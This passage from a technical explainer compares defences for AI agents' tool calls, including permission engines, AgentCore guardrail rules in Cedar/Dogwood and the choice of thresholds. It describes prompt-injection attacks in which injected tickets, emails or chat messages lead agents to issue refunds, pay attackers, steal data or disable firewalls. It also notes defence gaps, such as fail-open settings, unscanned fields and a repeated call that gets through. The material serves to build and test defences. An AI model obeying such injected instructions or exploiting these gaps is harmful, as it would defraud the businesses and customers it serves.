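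| Question about the call | Possible answers | Refund on order 67890 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | true, false | true |
| Is the user's goal clear? | clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible | clear |
| Could the action do irreversible harm or disclose private data? | high, low | high |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned | direct |
| Does the request justify the arguments? | aligned, misaligned | misaligned |

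The engine checks nine rules in sequence and applies the first that matches. It denies calls with misaligned arguments, including this refund. It would allow the refund if the arguments were aligned, because the goal is clear and the tool serves it directly. It always denies risky calls with an ambiguous goal and calls for which the model returns an invalid description. The rules contain no order numbers or task names, so they can cover requests nobody anticipated. When the engine denies a call, it returns the reason, and the agent can try again with the right order number.

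To test whether the questions help, Ma and colleagues removed them and had the same model output "permit" or "deny" directly from the same information about each call.

| Agent and judging model | Attack success, questions and rules | Attack success, direct verdict | Tasks completed, questions and rules | Tasks completed, direct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.20% | 0.61% | 45.66% | 41.96% |
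| Qwen3-235B | 0.00% | 0.25% | 29.25% | 12.75% |

The differences in attack success are tiny, so the main benefit was fewer blocked tasks, especially with Qwen3-235B. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the typed answers and say that only the required output differed. But the prompts they publish also differ in their instructions. MetaPermit's prompt explains at length that tool results are untrusted and how to judge whether arguments fit the request, while the direct prompt only lists two kinds of security risk. Better instructions in the direct prompt might have narrowed the gap.

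Fixed rules also didn't make the decisions stable. When Ma and colleagues ran 50 queries 20 times each, MetaPermit gave the same verdict every time for 42% of them, compared with 32% for the direct model. The rules absorb only some of the variation in the answers.

According to Ma and colleagues, text that the agent retrieves can't affect the first two answers because they depend only on the user's request. Their implementation doesn't guarantee this, because one model answers all five questions and its input includes the tool results. In their tests, injections aimed at this model changed the first answer to a favourable one in 2.1% of calls, the second in 1.1% and the risk answer in 16.8%. None of the 95 malicious calls passed, because at least one of the alignment answers still blocked each one.

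### Checking drafted policies in ActGov

In Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, the model does most of its work before deployment. It drafts rules from tool specifications, examples of legitimate tasks and records of attacks. The rules test a fixed set of properties, such as whether an argument came from the user or from untrusted content. A solver then looks for a case in which the drafted policy would break a safety requirement. If *r* is a possible combination of properties, *v* a verdict, *P* the policy and *A* the requirement, it searches for

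∃ *r*, *v*: *P(r, v)* ∧ ¬*A(r, v)*.

If it finds such a case, the model revises the rules. If none exists for any requirement, administrators review the policy and the system freezes it. While the agent runs, a model may still fill in some of the properties, but it can't change the rules.

This gives more assurance about the rules than Progent's solver, which only compares one policy with the next, but it doesn't ensure that the properties are correct. If the model labels an attacker's address as one the user supplied, the system applies the verified policy to a false description.

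Zhang and colleagues report that, with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent on AgentDojo, ActGov reduced attack success from 6.1% to 0% but also reduced completion of tasks without attacks from 87.8% to 75.5%. They ran Progent on the same cases, and it allowed 0.8% of attacks but completed 81.6% of tasks. On AgentDyn, however, ActGov completed 60.0% of tasks and Progent 21.7%, compared with 76.7% for the undefended agent. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks in which some third-party instructions are legitimate.

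ActGov had an advantage in this comparison because its policies came from one half of each benchmark's attack cases and the tests used the other half. The completion figures for AgentDyn are consistent with a test on all 60 tasks, so the developers had probably already seen the test tasks, though with different injections. The released policies include rules for GitHub verification and shopping coupons. When Zhang and colleagues applied the AgentDojo policies to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of tasks. A retailer that adds new tools should therefore expect to draft and check its policies again.

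### Prerequisites in PolicyGuide

A refund that fits the request can still be premature, for example if the agent hasn't identified the customer or the order hasn't been delivered. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a model to convert a company's written policy into a graph of steps. Before the agent answers each customer message, a second model determines which steps are complete and gives the agent instructions for what to do next. A tool result must confirm facts such as eligibility, but the customer's messages can establish consent. A tool that changes records becomes available once the conversation reaches the step that authorises it.

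PolicyGuide blocks only the first unauthorised change after each customer message. It removes the call and sends the agent a correction, but if the agent immediately repeats the call, the repeat goes through. Calls also go through if the checking model fails with an error. Kang and colleagues therefore call PolicyGuide advisory. The retailer could use it to help the agent follow procedure, but would still need the gateway to enforce the limits.

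Kang and colleagues tested it on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. With GPT 5.4 as both agent and checker, the share of tasks completed in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62% on average. Most of the gain came from telecoms, where the policy requires long sequences of steps. In retail, the rise from 59.6% to 61.4% was not statistically significant. In a separate test on 20 airline tasks, simulated customers lied to get changes they weren't entitled to, and their success rate fell from 20.0% to 8.7%. Conversations took about five and a half times as long, and the checking model cost between $0.34 and $0.56 per task.

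### Comparing the results

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the field has no agreed way to evaluate such systems. It argues for measuring false denials, delay and the burden on users, as well as attacks stopped. Published results cover these measures unevenly.

| System | Tested by | Benchmark and agent model | Attack success, before and after | Tasks completed under attack, before and after | Time per task |
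|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | Li and colleagues | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2%, 0% | 55.2%, 62.1% | 1.63× |
| MetaPermit | Ma and colleagues | AgentDojo and AgentDyn, Qwen3-235B | 26.5%, 0% | 62.4%, 50.1% | Not reported |
| ActGov | Zhang and colleagues | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1%, 0% | 83.9%, 71.3% | Not reported |
| Progent | Zhang and colleagues | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1%, 0.8% | 83.9%, 79.9% | Not reported |
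| PolicyGuide | Kang and colleagues | τ²-bench, GPT 5.4 | 20.0%, 8.7% (lying customers) | 42%, 62% (no attacks, all four attempts) | About 5.5× |

These figures show that fixed rules enforcing a model's interpretation of the task can stop nearly all of AgentDojo's standard attacks. The figures can't be used to rank the designs, because the agents and attacks differ between most rows.

With MiniMax-M2.7, only 2.85% of attacks succeeded without any defence. MetaPermit reduced this to 0.08%, and Ma and colleagues found that no harmful call had run in the remaining cases. However, task completion under attack fell by almost nine percentage points. A retailer might reject that trade-off for an agent that only reads tickets but accept it for one that pays refunds.

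### Requests that leave the decision to the data

Most of the lost work comes from tasks that the request doesn't spell out. With MiniMax-M2.7, MetaPermit completed 69.4% of attacked AgentDojo tasks, compared with 72.0% for the undefended agent. The losses were much larger on AgentDyn, where completion with Qwen3-235B fell from 45% to 9% on shopping tasks and from 69% to 19% on GitHub tasks. CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks in tests by Ma and colleagues or by Zhang and colleagues, because it has to set its program before the necessary information arrives.

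*Trident* (2026) sorts requests by how much they depend on outside content. "Send an email to Jane telling her I'll be 15 minutes late" specifies the whole task. A request to finish the catering tasks in Jane's email specifies the sender and the subject, but the actions depend on the email. "Do what Jane's email says" specifies only where to find the instructions, and in that case no policy can always distinguish what the user wants from what an attacker wants.

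The support agent's usual instruction, to work through the customers' tickets, is close to that last kind. A plan for it would have to permit refunds and emails for any ticket, so it would be barely narrower than the standing rules. The retailer could narrow the scope by starting a separate task for each ticket. Each plan could then permit one refund and one reply, both tied to the customer whom the ticket system records as the author.

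Tying a permission to a trusted record also helps when the right recipient appears only in untrusted data. In *Trident*'s example, a manager forwards a caterer's invoice and the user asks the agent to deal with it. The email names the caterer, but it might also contain an attacker's bank account. An administrator has already written a template that permits one payment of up to $5,000 to an account listed in a vendor record on file. A model selects this template before the agent reads the email. The email can influence which of three approved vendors gets the money, but it can't supply a new account. No trusted record contains the amount, so the template can only cap it.

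For refunds, the template could permit one payment of up to $500 on order θ, if the order system lists θ under the ticket's author. Instructions injected through a ticket could then at most affect which of that author's orders is refunded. A genuine request that involves someone else's order, such as a gift, would need a person's approval.

*Trident*'s benchmark has 45 tasks that require the agent to read untrusted data. Under attack, the system completed between 54% and 74% of them, depending on the model. On average, it completed more than any other defence tested. No tested attack succeeded when a person reviewed the calls that the policy didn't cover. The agent failed at least a quarter of the tasks, so a retailer would need staff to finish some of the work.

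### When the model misreads the task

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that the permissions estimated for a task can be too narrow or too broad. Permissions that are too narrow cause false denials. For example, if the model decides that a delivery question needs only read permission, the agent can't send the answer. ToolFence's reviewing model can add the missing permission, and in ToolFence's tests this recovered a good deal of blocked work.

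The same reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and grant permissions that are too broad. Li and colleagues found that this sometimes happened in the long attacks on ToolFence, because a harmful step looked like a necessary part of the task. The rules then enforced the overly broad permissions. Progent can avoid this if a person reviews each expansion of permissions and recognises the harmful step.

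Li and colleagues also found that ToolFence can fail even when it reads the request correctly. Five unauthorised calls passed all of its checks, all from an AgentDojo task in which the user's own request gives the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. The evidence check correctly found the number in the request. To catch the fraud, the system would need a trusted record of the landlord's account.

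A standing scope limits the damage from a misreading. Let *S* be the calls that the retailer's fixed rules permit and *T* the calls that the model's plan permits. If a call must satisfy both, the agent can make only the calls in

*S* ∩ *T*.

*Trident* requires every call to pass a root policy that an administrator wrote before deployment, even if the user has approved the call. If the retailer did the same, a model that mistook a delivery question for a refund request could add `issue_refund` to the plan, but the $500 limit would still apply. The retailer should therefore keep its gateway rules when it adds task-specific permissions, and use the model's plan only to remove access that those rules allow.

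## How does a guardrail's result become a policy input?

None of the limits described so far depends on what a text means. The gateway can check a refund's amount, and a plan can tie the refund to one order, but neither can determine whether a ticket contains an injection or an email contains a card number. A guardrail can estimate this. For a rule to use the estimate, other software has to send the guardrail the right text, pass the result to the policy engine in a form it can read, and handle cases where no result arrives.

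### What a guardrail returns

| Form | Example | What a rule can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | HIGH | Match particular labels |
| Score for each category | Jailbreak 0.6, prompt leakage 0.2 | Compare each score with a threshold |
| Matched text | An email address at characters 12 to 28 | Test whether the text contains that type of data |
| Verdict with reasons | Reject, because of personal data | Follow the verdict, or treat some reasons differently |
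| Error | Service unavailable | Nothing, unless other software turns the error into a value |

Bedrock Guardrails, the AWS service behind AgentCore's scores, can return several of these forms. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* describes a result whose confidence is NONE, LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH. These labels make a rule easy to read, but AWS sets the boundaries between them, so a retailer that finds blocking only HIGH results too lenient has to block every MEDIUM result as well.

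In June 2026 AWS released an interface that returns scores and lets the calling software decide what to do with them. AWS's *InvokeGuardrailChecks* describes a severity score for each category of harmful content and prompt attack, and a confidence score for each item of sensitive data. AWS's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* explains that severity measures how strongly the content matches the category, not how certain the model is. A severity of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean a 40% chance of an attack. Both scores rise from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so thresholds of 0.45 and 0.55 produce the same decisions.

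For sensitive data, the result also gives the position of each item. An application can use the positions to mask a card number and send the rest of the message. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* points out that a policy engine permits or denies a call without changing it, so it can't do this masking. Redpanda, whose agent platform also runs on Bedrock Guardrails, masks data in the guardrail instead. An administrator can set a sensitive-data check to record a match, block the request or anonymise the data.

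The list of sensitive items can be incomplete because it stops at 1,000 items, according to AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores*. A marker called `truncated` is set if there are more. A card number near the end of a long customer list might be missing from the results, so software that reads them should treat a truncated result as an unfinished check. AWS recommends splitting very long text into smaller pieces.

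A verdict with reasons leaves less for the rule to decide. MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy* describes a web-service gateway that adds headers to each response, giving the decision (allow or reject) and reasons such as personal data or a forbidden topic. Other software could use the reasons to send some rejections to a person. But a verdict doesn't show whether the text only just failed the check, so a rule that receives only the verdict can't apply a stricter threshold to refunds than to emails.

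### How AgentCore gets a score

AgentCore has supported guardrail conditions in its rules since 17 June 2026, when AWS published AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). The guardrail can examine the inputs of any call through the gateway and the output of any call that the policy allowed. Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, gives an engineer's account of how it works in practice. If the support agent proposes an email, the process is as follows:

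1. The gateway intercepts the `send_email` call.
2. The policy service finds the fields that the guardrail conditions name, such as the body of the email.
3. It sends the text of those fields to Bedrock Guardrails, using the gateway's permissions.
4. Bedrock Guardrails returns the scores, and the policy service adds them to the facts that the engine can test.
5. The engine compares the scores with the thresholds in the rules, evaluates the other conditions and returns allow or deny.

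The retailer doesn't have to change the agent's code, but it has to give the gateway permission to call the guardrail. AWS's command-line tool grants that permission automatically for a new gateway but not for an existing one.

Plain Cedar can't express a guardrail condition. AWS added it in Dogwood, an open-source language that accepts every valid Cedar rule and has extra kinds of condition. The proofs by Cutler and colleagues concern Cedar and predate these additions. A rule that stops the support agent from emailing card numbers could read:

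```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway identifier>"
) when guardrails {
  BedrockGuardrails::SensitiveInformation(
    ["CREDIT_DEBIT_CARD_NUMBER"],
    [context.input.body])
  .maxConfidenceScore()
  .greaterThan(decimal("0.5"))
};
```

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `forbid` | A match denies the call, even if a permit rule allows it |
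| `principal` | The rule applies to every caller |
| `action == …` | It covers only the email tool |
| `resource == …` | It covers only this gateway |
| `when guardrails` | The condition needs a guardrail's result |
| `SensitiveInformation` | The detector to run |
| `["CREDIT_DEBIT_CARD_NUMBER"]` | The type of data to look for |
| `[context.input.body]` | The field to examine |
| `.maxConfidenceScore()` | Takes the highest score if the detector finds several card numbers |
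| `.greaterThan(decimal("0.5"))` | The threshold; scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 exceed it |

The `action` line has to name the tool. When Jinno left the tool out to cover every action, AgentCore rejected the rule because it needs the tool's schema to find the field. The retailer therefore has to repeat the rule for each tool that sends text out.

A rule can also combine a guardrail condition with ordinary ones. In Cedar, a rule with several `when` clauses applies only if all of them are true, and Dogwood works the same way. The retailer could add a clause that exempts emails to its own fraud team, who may need the card number.

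This rule partly fills a gap in plain Cedar, which can't search the body of an email for sensitive data. But the detector only identifies the type of data and can't tell whose it is. If the retailer used it to look for postal or email addresses, it couldn't distinguish a message that confirms a customer's own address from one that reveals somebody else's. The retailer would still need the `reply_to_ticket` tool to control who receives the message.

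A call to `issue_refund` contains only an order number and an amount, so an injection detector has no text to examine. The injected text arrived earlier, in the result of `read_ticket`, so a forbid rule for refunds can't get the ticket's score from a field of the refund call. The retailer can instead check the ticket when `read_ticket` returns it, or carry a warning forward in the session's history.

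### The three detector families

AgentCore's rules can call three families of detector. The default thresholds come from Jinno's test.

| Family | What it looks for | Kind of score | Default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | Violence, hate, sexual content, insults, misconduct | Severity | 0.2 |
| Prompt attack | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, prompt leakage | Severity | 0.4 |
| Sensitive information | 31 types of data, such as phone and card numbers | Confidence | 0.2 |

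A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model ignore its restrictions, and prompt leakage is when a model is made to reveal its system prompt. The content filter's score is named `confidenceScore` in the rule language, but the underlying interface returns a severity. An administrator who sets a threshold of 0.8 on this score to block only near-certain cases would instead block only severe ones.

The default thresholds are also ambiguous at the boundary. The rule that AWS's command-line tool generated for Jinno matches scores greater than 0.2. Scores move in steps of 0.2, so the lowest score it matches is 0.4. A rule that AWS generated from a written policy, to stop Social Security numbers in dispute descriptions, uses the same default for sensitive data but matches scores of 0.2 or more. Two administrators who accept the default could therefore block different texts. Choosing the threshold requires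 tests on real traffic.

The choice of category can matter more than the threshold. Jinno (2026), in *[Update] InvokeGuardrailChecks API has been added to Amazon Bedrock!*, reports a plain attack text that scored 1.0 as a jailbreak and 1.0 as prompt leakage, but 0 as prompt injection. A rule that tested only for prompt injection would have let it through at any threshold. The retailer should test all three categories, using three forbid rules if necessary, since a match on any forbid rule denies the call.

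The same text doesn't always get the same score. In one of Jinno's tests, the gateway blocked a violent sentence in Japanese three times out of four, probably because the sentence's score varied around the threshold. A person who resubmits a blocked message may therefore get a different result.

### Why a guardrail belongs in a forbid rule

Let *A* be the set of calls that the retailer's other rules allow, and *D* the set of calls whose score exceeds the threshold. If the retailer puts the guardrail in a forbid rule, the engine allows

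*A* \ *D*,

which means the calls in *A* that are not in *D*. This set can't be larger than *A*. If the detector misses every attack, the retailer is left with the limits it already had. If it flags everything, the agent stops working, but nobody gains access.

A permit rule can have the opposite effect. Let *C* be the calls that meet the permit rule's other conditions. If no forbid rule applies to them, the engine allows

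*A* ∪ (*C* \ *D*).

Suppose the retailer adds a reason field to `issue_refund` and permits refunds of up to $900 if its text scores below the threshold. A low score now raises the amount the agent is authorised to refund from $500 to $900, so an injection that the detector misses can get a $900 refund.

A guardrail condition in a permit rule is less dangerous if the rule already contains the role and the $500 limit, because the condition then narrows the rule. But any other permit rule that covers the call will allow it without checking the guardrail condition. A forbid rule avoids this problem because it overrides every permit.

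AgentCore denies requests by default, so a policy with only a guardrail rule would have blocked everything in Jinno's test. Jinno therefore added a rule that permits every action on the gateway. This is convenient for testing the guardrail, but it makes *A* the set of all calls, so no other rule limits an attack that the guardrail misses. The retailer should instead combine the guardrail rule with its existing permit rules for support staff.

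### Withholding a result after the tool has run

AgentCore has a third kind of rule, `suppressOutput`, for content that doesn't exist until a tool has run. If the engine permits the call, the tool runs and the gateway sends the named part of its output to the guardrail. If the score exceeds the threshold, the gateway returns an error instead of the output. Jinno used such a rule to look for email addresses in an agent's answers. The gateway returned an ordinary answer and withheld one that contained an address.

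For the support agent, this rule fits most naturally on `read_ticket`, where the prompt-attack detector can examine the ticket's text. If the rule matches, the model never reads the injection. The gateway can't remove the suspicious sentence and pass on the rest, so a member of staff has to handle the ticket instead of the agent. An honest customer who quotes a fraudulent email would therefore wait longer for an answer. Jinno tested agents and models behind the gateway, not individual tools, so the retailer would need to try the rule on its own tool first.

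`suppressOutput` gives much weaker protection for tools that change something. If the retailer applied it to `issue_refund`, the guardrail would examine the confirmation only after the refund had gone out. Withholding the confirmation could even lead to a second refund, because the model might interpret the error as a failed refund and call the tool again. To prevent a harmful refund, a rule has to deny the call before it runs.

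Checks on output also conflict with streaming, in which a model's answer appears piece by piece as the model writes it. A gateway can't check the whole answer for a card number until the answer is complete. Jinno requested streamed answers with and without a `suppressOutput` rule:

| Source of the answer | With input checks only | With `suppressOutput` |
|---|---|---|
| Model on Amazon Bedrock | Text arrived over several seconds | Nothing for about 10 seconds, then the whole answer within 0.2 seconds |
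| Model on Microsoft's Azure | Text arrived over several seconds | The gateway returned an error |
| Agent that streams its answers | Not reported | The gateway returned an error |

After Jinno deleted the rule, the gateway kept holding back the output until Jinno switched the policy engine to log-only mode or replaced it. This may be a bug in a new release, but it is a good reason to test `suppressOutput` on a separate policy engine first.

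MuleSoft's gateway instead lets streamed responses through unchecked, even when the administrator has switched on the check for responses. Users see text immediately, but an administrator who looks only at that setting might believe that the guardrail examines every answer. The conflict between streaming and checking does not arise for the support agent's tickets if `read_ticket` returns each message in one piece, but it does arise when a chat window streams the agent's replies to customers.

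### Fields that the guardrail doesn't examine

The email rule above names only `context.input.body`. If the email tool also has a subject line, the agent can put a card number there and the detector will never receive it. The administrator can add the subject to the list of fields, but must remember to update the list whenever a developer adds a field to the tool. Default deny doesn't help, because a permit rule that allows the call allows it with any text in the new field.

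Field names also differ between targets. The agent in Jinno's test received its text in a field called `prompt`, while the models received theirs in `messages`, so a guardrail rule copied from one to the other would need a different path.

An administrator can examine everything instead of choosing fields. For traffic between agents, MuleSoft's *A2A v1 Bedrock Guardrails Policy* sends the entire request and response to the guardrail. This leaves no field unchecked, but the detector also scans more harmless text. Speakeasy's *Guardrails*, the documentation for a product that scans agents' sessions, warns that examining more content catches more real risks but also produces more false positives. If the support agent's whole `send_email` call were scanned for email addresses, the recipient's address would match every time.

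Where the guardrail sits also determines what it can examine. According to Redpanda's *How Guardrails Work*, an administrator attaches a guardrail to a model provider, and it then checks every request to that provider and every response. The guardrail would therefore check a ticket sent to the model, whichever tool had fetched it, but not an email that ordinary program code sends without involving the model.

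### One record for facts and detector results

In AgentCore, each guardrail rule specifies its own detector and fields. Another design collects everything known about a call in a single record before any rule runs. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) built such a defence for OpenClaw, an agent that can use a person's email, chats, files and shell.

The defence has two layers. Before the model reads a prompt, a pattern matcher searches it for suspicious instructions. The matcher reports what it finds but doesn't decide whether any tool may run. When the model later proposes a tool call, the second layer builds a record that contains:

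- the tool's name and arguments
- a standard description of what the tool does
- an assessment of the command to run, and an estimate of its cost
- the detector results
- the state of the session, including whether untrusted content has entered it

Fixed rules then return allow, review or block, and a call marked for review waits for a person's approval. Because the record describes what a command does, the rules can treat a shell command that inspects local files differently from one that reads passwords or sends data to an outside address. The rules can also combine a weak warning from the detector with a risky action, when neither would justify blocking the call on its own.

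The review option suits uncertain scores. AgentCore's engine can only allow or deny, so every score falls on one side of the threshold. For applications that make their own decisions, AWS provides sample code that blocks harmful content at a severity of 0.8 or more, sends scores from 0.4 up to 0.8 to a person and logs anything lower.

Zhao and colleagues tested OpenClaw on a virtual machine with working email, chat and web access and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They ran 169 injection attacks with goals such as stealing data, switching off the firewall and transferring money. A model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and the researchers also checked for effects such as sent emails and transfers. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the agent's model, 27.2% of attacks succeeded without the defence and none with it.

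| Where the injection arrived | Attacks | Successes without the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 15 |
| Email | 50 | 10 |
| Local documents | 50 | 17 |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 4 |
| Public web posts | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 169 | 46 |

The 0% result is weaker evidence for using detector results in policy than it looks. Zhao and colleagues wrote seven of the rules specifically for the resources under attack, such as the wallet, and they warn against reading the result as general protection. They tested the defence with only one model, and newer models have since overtaken it. They also counted calls sent for review as stopped, so the result depends on the reviewer refusing them. They tested both layers together and didn't measure how many attacks the rules would have stopped without the pattern matcher.

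A detector can't make up for a wrong record of who sent a message. Without the defence, the group-chat attacks succeeded with all five models that Zhao and colleagues tried. OpenClaw labelled messages from group members as if they came from its user, even when the sender had no permission to message the agent directly. If the record named the true sender, a rule could refuse such a request without estimating what the message means.

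The defence rarely interrupted ordinary work. In a test on 123 harmless tasks, the policy interrupted nine of the agent's 899 tool calls (1.0%), sending eight to a person and blocking one. If each interruption fell in a different task, about 7% of tasks had one. Zhao and colleagues point out that their custom rules didn't cover many of the tools in these tasks, so a user with more sensitive resources should expect more interruptions.

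### A policy that decides when to call a model

AgentCore calls its guardrail before the policy engine reaches a decision. In an example from Quarkus, a framework for Java applications, the policy itself determines whether a more resource-intensive check is needed. The policy is written in Rego, the language of the general-purpose policy engine Open Policy Agent, and controls whether a customer's message reaches a car-rental company's support agent. It doesn't authorise tool calls, but the same logic could produce a score for them.

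The policy compares the message with a list of phrases and patterns, each with a weight. Let *s* be the highest weight among the matches, or 0 if nothing matches. The policy then does one of three things:

| Pattern score | What the policy does |
|---|---|
| *s* > 0.7 | Blocks the message |
| 0 < *s* ≤ 0.7 | Asks a language model for a score, and blocks the message if that score exceeds 0.7 |
| *s* = 0 | Allows the message |

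The policy makes the decision using a numerical score from the model. Most messages need only the pattern check, which takes under a millisecond according to Quarkus. In its sample run, a small model on the developer's own machine took 74 seconds to score one message.

The quick check flags some harmless messages and misses some attacks, and the model can correct only some of these errors. The word "password" has a weight of 0.4, so if a customer writes that they have forgotten theirs, the model checks the message too. But "cancel all the bookings" matches a pattern with a weight of 0.85, so the policy blocks it without using the model, although it is a reasonable request to a car-rental company. An attack that matches no pattern scores 0 and also never reaches the model. The policy saves time by letting the pattern list alone decide messages with high or low scores.

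### What happens when the score is missing

A guardrail can fail to return a score. The AWS interface, for example, can return an error because the caller has exceeded its quota, the service is unavailable or the gateway lacks permission. A missing score is different from an empty list of sensitive items, which means the check ran and found nothing.

When the retailer runs its own policy engine and supplies the score itself, the effect of a missing score on the call depends on how the retailer wrote the rule. Cedar skips a rule that tries to read a missing attribute. In Rego, a missing value is undefined, and a rule that depends on it produces no result.

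| Language | Rule | Decision if the score is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Permit if the score is at most 0.4 | Deny, unless another permit rule matches |
| Cedar | Forbid if the score is above 0.4 | Allow, if a permit rule matches |
| Cedar | Forbid if a score exists and is above 0.4 | Allow, if a permit rule matches |
| Cedar | Forbid unless a score exists and is at most 0.4 | Deny |
| Rego | Allow if the score is at most 0.4; otherwise the default is to deny | Deny |
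| Rego | Deny if the score is above 0.4; allow whatever no deny rule matches | Allow |

So the forbid rule, which is the safer place for a guardrail when the score exists, fails open in its simplest form when the score is missing. Testing that the score exists doesn't help, for the same reason that the trainee rule missed a login token without a `status` claim. The retailer should instead deny every call without an acceptable score:

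```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) unless {
  context has injection_score &&
  context.injection_score.lessThanOrEqual(decimal("0.4"))
};
```

If the score is missing, the `has` test is false, so the exception doesn't apply and the engine denies the refund. The rule can't grant access by itself, because a permit rule must also allow the refund. This version works for a retailer that builds its own requests, but not in AgentCore, where AWS doesn't let rules read additional context fields of this kind.

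Default values can hide a missing input. The Quarkus policy sets the pattern score to 0 unless the message gives it another value. If the text is missing from the input, the score stays at 0 and the policy allows the message, just as it would allow harmless text. The Java program around the policy, by contrast, treats a missing decision as a refusal. It also always supplies a text field, so the problem would appear only if another program used the same policy with a different field name.

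### Failing open and failing closed

Jinno discovered by accident that AgentCore denies a request when it can't evaluate a guardrail rule, whereas Cedar would skip the rule. Jinno had written a single forbid rule to cover a model on Amazon Bedrock and another on Azure. AgentCore accepted the rule but then denied every request to the Azure model, including harmless ones. According to the error message, AgentCore couldn't evaluate a guardrail policy because an attribute was missing. Separate rules for the two models fixed the problem. Jinno didn't test what happens when the guardrail service itself is down, so a retailer should test that case before relying on AgentCore to deny requests during an outage.

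MuleSoft lets the administrator choose what happens to a request when the guardrail doesn't respond in time. By default, its gateway waits up to five seconds, then rejects the request with a "service unavailable" error. If the administrator turns on the "Fail Open" setting, the request goes ahead unchecked. MuleSoft presents this as a configuration for high availability, and its example shortens the wait to three seconds. A shorter wait keeps the service fast, but more slow checks count as failures, and with "Fail Open" on, those requests go through unchecked.

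Suppose the retailer's agent sends 5,000 emails a day and the check returns no result for one in a thousand. Failing closed delays only five emails a day, which staff can send by hand, while failing open sends those five unexamined, though most are probably harmless. During an outage of several hours, however, failing closed could stop all of the agent's emails, and the retailer would be under much more pressure to switch the check off. Failing open also benefits an attacker who can cause an outage or wait for one.

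The retailer can decide separately for each tool whether to block a call when the guardrail fails to return a result. It should block `send_email`, because the agent can't recall an email that contains a card number. Either choice is possible for `read_ticket`. If the retailer allows the call, a ticket containing a prompt injection may reach the model, but the $500 limit still applies to any refund the model then requests. If it blocks the call, staff have to read the tickets themselves until the guardrail recovers.

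## At what score should a call be denied?

When the guardrail does return a score, the retailer still has to choose a threshold. A lower one stops more attacks but also blocks more honest customers. Three rates describe how a detector performs at a given threshold:

- The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate calls that it flags.
- The miss rate is the share of harmful calls that it fails to flag. Recall is the share it does flag, so a miss rate of 10% means a recall of 90%.
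- Precision is the share of flagged calls that really are harmful.

### Why most denials are wrong when attacks are rare

Suppose the support agent makes 100,000 calls, of which 100 are harmful, and the retailer denies every call that the detector flags. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the results would be:

| | Harmful calls | Legitimate calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
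| Allowed | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 denials are right, or about 8%. Legitimate calls outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even 1% of them is far more than 90% of the harmful ones. If π is the share of calls that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

For half of the denials to be right at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

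If one call in ten were harmful, the same detector would have a precision of 91%. Precision measured on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision in use. AgentDojo, for example, has far more attack cases than ordinary tasks, while attacks make up a much smaller share of the retailer's tickets. Recall and the false-positive rate are better guides if the test texts resemble the retailer's own.

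### Weighing the two mistakes

A detector that is wrong in 92% of its denials can still be worth using if wrong approvals cost much more than false denials. Let *p* be the probability that a call is harmful, *C*_block the cost of a false denial and *C*_miss the cost of a wrong approval. Denying the call costs (1 − *p*)*C*_block on average, and allowing it costs *pC*_miss. The retailer should deny the call when allowing it would cost more:

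*pC*_miss > (1 − *p*)*C*_block,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*_block / (*C*_block + *C*_miss).

With invented costs for two of the agent's tools, the rule gives very different limits:

| Tool | Cost of a false denial | Cost of a wrong approval | Deny if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | $5, because staff have to read the ticket | $5, because later checks stop most of what an injection attempts | 50% |
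| `issue_refund` | $10, because staff have to check the order and the customer waits | $450, the amount refunded | 2.2% |

A call that the detector flags has an 8% chance of being harmful, which is high enough to justify blocking a refund but not withholding a ticket. If all 100,000 calls were $450 refunds, blocking the flagged ones would save $40,500 and cause $9,990 of extra work. If they were all tickets, it would save $450 and cause $4,995 of extra work. A single limit for both tools would therefore be wrong for at least one of them. If the limit were a 2.2% chance of harm, staff would have to read many harmless tickets. If it were 50%, the agent could pay refunds that were almost as likely to be fraudulent as not.

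The limit can also vary with the call's arguments. For a $15 refund, it rises to 10/25, or 40%. The costs needn't be exact, since doubling the cost of a wrong refund only lowers the limit from 2.2% to 1.1%. Setting a limit is harder for calls that could leak personal data, because the retailer has no obvious price for a leak.

The retailer could also send a call to a manager instead of allowing or denying it. Suppose a review costs $2 and the manager always decides correctly. Review is then cheaper than allowing a $450 refund if *p* is above 2/450, or 0.4%, and cheaper than denying it if *p* is below 1 − 2/10, or 80%. In practice, managers make mistakes and get tired of reviewing harmless calls, so the range of *p* that triggers a review should be narrower.

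### Turning a score into a probability

The cost rule needs a probability, but the guardrail returns a score. A calibrated score matches the observed frequency of harm, so 40% of the calls with a score of 0.4 turn out to be harmful. AWS's *Score definitions* confirms that severity scores aren't probabilities of this kind.

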